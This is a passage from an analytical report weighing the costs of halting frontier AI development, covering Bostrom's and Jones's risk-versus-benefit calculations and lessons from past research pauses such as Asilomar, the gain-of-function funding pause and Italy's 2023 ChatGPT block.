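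Whether the need for trials limits the harm of a halt depends on what better models would contribute. If companies already have more promising compounds than they can afford to test, a model that designs still more will add few drugs. A model that could predict which compounds will fail would make every trial more productive, so losing it would harm patients much more. Mythos 5.1's success rate doesn't settle this, because it measures only how often proteins bind to their targets, and a drug has to do much more.

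Slow trials also delay the harm from a halt but don't prevent it. If trials and approval take eight years, a drug designed by a model in 2027 would reach patients in 2035, and a two-year halt would push that to 2037. Almost nobody would die for lack of that drug during the halt, so the halt would seem to do little harm at the time. The argument from unused potential is therefore strong for the next few years but weaker for a halt that lasts decades.

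### Bostrom's calculation of how long to wait

Bostrom tries to weigh the deaths that advanced AI might prevent against the risk that it kills everyone. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He counts only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them an average of 1,400 more years.

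If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety work reduces the risk. On his assumptions, it is worth waiting a little longer as long as

s × P + 1/L > m × (1 − P)

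P is the current risk of catastrophe, s is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk, m is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and L is life expectancy after a successful launch. The left side is what people gain by waiting, mainly a safer launch, and the right side is what they lose because some of them die before the launch.

Take a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. At first, safety work removes risk at about 2.1 percentage points a year, while ordinary deaths cost about 2.0 points, so waiting is slightly better. After 8.1 months the risk is down to 18.6%, the two sides are equal, and the best choice is to launch. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

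| Change to this example | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Starting risk of 5% | None |
| Starting risk of 50% | 9.4 years |
| Safety work halves the risk every year | 2.6 years |
| Future years count for 3% less with each year that passes | 2.6 years |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | About 11 years |
| The world's actual current death rate | Roughly 10 years |

The waits for a 20-year gain and for the actual death rate come from putting those numbers into the formula; Bostrom doesn't give them. The death rate matters because the calculation spreads deaths evenly over 40 remaining years, so 2.5% of people die every year from the start. The real figure, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.75%, since most people alive today will die much later. The example therefore overstates the loss from a short delay by a factor of about three.

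In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can study it, so he favors a late pause, often of a few months to about a year. This assumes developers can hold the finished system safely in the meantime, which Gan's scenario does not.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Commenters on LessWrong objected to counting only people who already exist, because extinction would also prevent every future generation. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the view he would hold all things considered. That is a large concession, and it means the calculation does not give a recommended date.

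The best launch date for superintelligence differs even among people alive today, because the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young can wait for a safer one. Medical progress would change the best date for everybody. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. People would therefore lose far less from a long halt if existing models turn out to be very good at medicine.

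### The wider economy

Some limits might help businesses at first. A rule reserving 70% of compute for customers would more than triple the supply to them at Larsen and Dean's example company. Gan's learn-first policy would cut customers off at first, but they would lose fairly little over five years.

Under a halt, businesses would keep the AI they have, and it could still become cheaper. Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work because Anthropic cut the price of reusing stored text, which it could have done without a new model. But Fable 5.1 can also match Fable 5 with less computation, and a halt would end that kind of saving. Bostrom lists recession among the ways a pause could go wrong. A recession is plausible because a halt would remove much of the reason to build data centers, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

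Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much danger faster growth would justify. In his model, AI makes everyone richer each year but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it continues. Society chooses when to stop, and then keeps its wealth and faces no further risk from AI.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year, and people today value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, expected well-being after T years is

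e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

Expected well-being is the chance of having survived multiplied by how good life is for the survivors. It is highest at 40 years, when people consume about 55 times as much and there is a 33% chance that everyone is dead. Expected well-being has risen only from 6 to 6.7 by then, so society would be accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 12% improvement.

If extra wealth loses its value faster, the best stopping point changes greatly. Replacing the second factor with 7 − e^(−0.1T), which also starts at 6 but can never exceed 7, moves it to four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. The yearly risk matters as much. At 2% a year, society shouldn't start, even with the first formula. At 1% a month, the limit the AI Futures Project suggested for each company, consumption would have to double every year to justify starting.

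These results concern wealth alone. As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also reduces ordinary deaths, so this calculation too depends heavily on medical gains that are still conjectural. Jones's calculation also leaves out safety research, so Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the option of pausing to make AI safer. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found cases in which society does best to pause first.

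## What earlier research pauses and bans did

Estimates of what an AI halt would cost are largely conjecture, but scientists and governments have paused or banned research and technologies before. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. Much of the world forbids heritable genome editing, which changes DNA that later generations inherit. In 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT.

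| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Heritable editing | ChatGPT in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Certain gene-splicing experiments | Federal money for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Editing sperm, eggs or embryos to make children | OpenAI's service to users in Italy |
| Whom it bound | Scientists, voluntarily | Researchers with US government funding | Everyone in countries that ban it; scientists elsewhere, by professional agreement | One company |
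| How long it lasted | About seven months | 38 months, against a planned 12 | Still in force | Four weeks |
| What ended it | A conference that agreed on safety rules | A new review policy | Nothing so far | OpenAI met the regulator's conditions |
| Whether people obeyed | Yes | Mostly | One scientist is known to have broken it | OpenAI did; some users got around it |
| Other work it caught | In hindsight, the experiments themselves were harmless | Mouse studies for MERS drugs; some flu surveillance | Little, because the limit is narrow | Programming and every other use of ChatGPT |

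### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Alarm about gene splicing started among the scientists doing it. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) traces much of the early fear and excitement to two graduate students in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, who planned experiments and abandoned some of them. By 1974 biologists could copy DNA from almost any organism. Some feared that they might accidentally give a harmless microbe resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make a toxin or cause cancer.

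Berg and several colleagues published an open letter in *Science* on July 26, 1974, asking scientists to hold off until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone complied, and calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

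The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. They had little data, and some of the best-known participants objected loudly, but after three days the conference concluded that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and similar bodies abroad then issued the rules. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, credits the success partly to the scientists settling the matter quickly, before a permanent opposition could form. He also thinks the public trusted them because they had raised the alarm even though it hindered their own work.

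The danger seems never to have existed. Over the next 30 years, scientists ran hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. Katja Grace, who studied the episode for MIRI as a possible lesson for AI, found that experts disagree about whether the scientists of 1974 should have known this already. Their caution delayed research by only seven months, but scientists learned that the work was safe by doing experiments afterwards, not from the pause itself.

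### The pause on gain-of-function research

Flu researchers first tried a voluntary pause. Two teams had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They ended the pause a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

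In 2014 U.S. government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened confidence in even the best laboratories. On October 17 the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Work under government contracts had to stop, but researchers with existing grants were formally only asked to pause, according to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research.

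NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. Its director, Francis Collins, later said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of those eventually received exemptions (Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). Seven exemptions came within about two months, five of them for studies of MERS in mice (KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014)).

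The mouse studies were the clearest case of research that the rule stopped needlessly. MERS had infected more than 900 people and killed over a third of them, but it didn't make mice ill, so researchers couldn't use mice to test drugs or vaccines. Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, was altering the virus to make mice ill. He told NPR, in an interview republished by WFDD, that adapting the virus to mice makes it less able to infect human cells, and that mice don't sneeze. The rule applied to any mammal, so he stopped. Even Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, thought the government should lift the pause on coronavirus work.

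The pause also affected flu surveillance. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told a federal advisory board that her stop-work order covered projects that tracked circulating flu viruses, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). The government replied in November that it had not meant to interrupt surveillance, and the board's minutes (NSABB, 2014) record that officials had sent researchers letters of clarification. The interruption was therefore probably short.

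The harm to vaccine development is harder to establish. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the H5N1 teams, told NPR (2014) that continued pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. But Adam, Magee and colleagues argued in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (2017) that the promised benefits of such flu experiments had yet to appear. Nobody measured how much progress was lost. The MERS projects were delayed by about two months, and the longer stop in flu research did harm only if that research would have been useful.

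Researchers who depended on American money generally complied, including Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands. The weak point may have been the officials who decided which projects the pause covered. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that in mid-2016 an NIH committee let a project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology go ahead after only informal checks. The organization campaigns on the issue, but it bases its account on the committee's emails.

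NIH lifted the three-year pause on December 19, 2017, when the health department adopted a formal review for the riskiest proposals. Collins did not consider the new policy a particularly significant change. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had supported the pause, called the review a small step forward but still wanted it to reject such experiments. Supporters and opponents of the pause still disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were.

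### Heritable genome editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He Jiankui spent three years in jail and China changed its law, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). The scientist is now free and doing gene-editing research again, without the government's support.

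Restraint continued after the breach. In 2019 specialists from seven countries proposed in *Nature* that governments agree not to approve such pregnancies "unless certain conditions are met", as quoted in BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. Other scientists disagreed. In May 2025 three organizations representing the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that their statement has no legal force. But the United States, Europe and much of the world already ban the practice, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*.

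Low demand has probably helped the restraint last. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue for waiting at least another ten years, for reasons that include a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethics. Few patients or companies lose much by waiting. This may be changing. In November 2025 the same three organizations repeated their call in response to commercial efforts to normalize heritable editing (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

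### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against OpenAI on March 30, 2023. It saw no legal basis for the company's mass collection of personal data to train its models. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on April 12, set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had until April 30 to explain how it used people's data, ask users their age, change the legal grounds it gave for training on their conversations, and let people correct or delete false information about themselves or object to its use. ChatGPT returned on April 28 after OpenAI met the demands, according to The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023).

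The sudden block let economists compare Italian programmers with those in neighboring countries, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that software releases by Italians who listed an employer or other organization fell by about 50% in the first two business days after it, then recovered. But only about 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a typical day, and broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

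The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 programmers. They found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of the programmers' work, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, possibly because ChatGPT in 2023 had been giving them faulty code.

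Both papers covered only a few days after the block. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers over four months and found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. It also found that beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky reported. The longer window makes the 6.4% loss the better estimate, but the disagreement about beginners is a reason to treat it with caution.

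Many Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, a 100-point index of Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points. Over the week, use of hard-to-detect connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. Programmers could also legally switch to GitHub Copilot, Claude or Google's Bard. The studies therefore measure the effects of losing one product with close substitutes, and would understate the harm of losing all such tools. They provide little evidence about the harm from a development halt, which would leave existing products running.

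### Narrow and broad limits

The moratorium on heritable editing has the narrowest wording. The 2019 version covered changes to sperm, eggs or embryos only when the purpose was to make children, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Companies that edit the cells of existing patients can continue their work, and their trade group helped lead the 2025 call. A clearly defined limit gives neighboring industries a reason to support a ban, because it separates their work from the work that frightens people. Makers of specialized medical AI might support a limit on frontier models for the same reason.

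The gain-of-function pause was also meant to be narrow, but officials considered nearly half the projects it stopped urgent enough to exempt. Imperiale and Casadevall (2014), in *Vagueness and costs of the pause on gain-of-function (GOF) experiments*, objected that the government had stopped the work before holding a meaningful discussion about it. Officials could have identified the problem with mice in an afternoon by consulting coronavirus researchers, rather than through two months of waivers.

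Officials can also broaden a definition when they apply it. In 2025, after a presidential order against "dangerous" gain-of-function research, NIH staff listed the projects that might qualify and removed those they judged safe. NIH's leadership called the removals inappropriate and ordered a pause on every project on the original list, according to the agency's statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

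Italy's order applied to one company in one country, but it took away the whole product. The regulator objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, yet the order blocked even uses that had little to do with that complaint, such as debugging code.

Under the virus rule, officials had to judge whether an experiment could "reasonably" be expected to produce a more dangerous virus. A rule against AI training runs expected to produce dangerous models would require the same kind of forecast, with less experience to base it on. Compute thresholds don't require that forecast. Like the "any mammal" wording, they're easy to apply but catch harmless work. The quick exemptions for MERS suggest a blunt rule can be tolerable if somebody has the authority and staff to grant exceptions within weeks.

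### How far the analogy with AI holds

None of these measures was meant to stop progress across a whole field. Biologists kept studying DNA in 1974, and virologists kept studying flu in 2015. The cases are therefore better evidence about restricting particular kinds of AI work than about stopping all frontier development. They also involved no rival who might gain decisive military or economic power by continuing, which is the central fear about AI.

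Commercial stakes are much higher in AI than they were in gene cloning in the 1970s. Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes, which he thought often involved economic self-interest and ethical conflicts that no conference could resolve. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argued similarly in September 2026 that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Gene cloning also attracted commercial interest then, as Yi's history shows, but the scientists at Asilomar did not answer to investors on that scale.

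Governments also had more financial leverage over virologists than they have over frontier AI companies. The United States could stop gain-of-function projects by withholding funding, and its later rules cover only research it funds. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money privately, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to use laws or control the supply of chips.

The small number of actors favors an AI halt. Only a few companies can build frontier models, fewer than the 39 researchers who signed the flu moratorium. A training run takes a huge number of chips for months, whereas He Jiankui needed only a laboratory and willing parents to create gene-edited babies. A lone scientist can't break an AI halt that way today, although better training methods could eventually make it possible.

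Some of these restrictions were easier to monitor than others. NIH could find most of the relevant virus projects in its own grant files, and anyone could check whether ChatGPT worked in Italy. But the world learned about the edited twins only after their birth, when punishment could deter others but not undo the act. Large AI data centers are also hard to hide, but as with the twins, outsiders may not know what a company's unreleased model can do until the company has published its weights, which nobody can recall.

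The pauses that ended did so when somebody completed a defined task, such as holding a conference, adopting a policy or meeting a regulator's list of requirements. Even so, both pauses on virus research ran far past their planned end dates. The restraint on heritable editing depends on unsettled questions of safety and public acceptance, and it is still in place. A halt on AI that ends when companies publish safety plans would probably be fairly short, but it might leave the danger unchanged. Virologists similarly got a review process without agreeing on the risk. A halt that ends only with scientific consensus on superintelligence could last as long as the restraint on heritable editing, but there would be far more pressure to break it.
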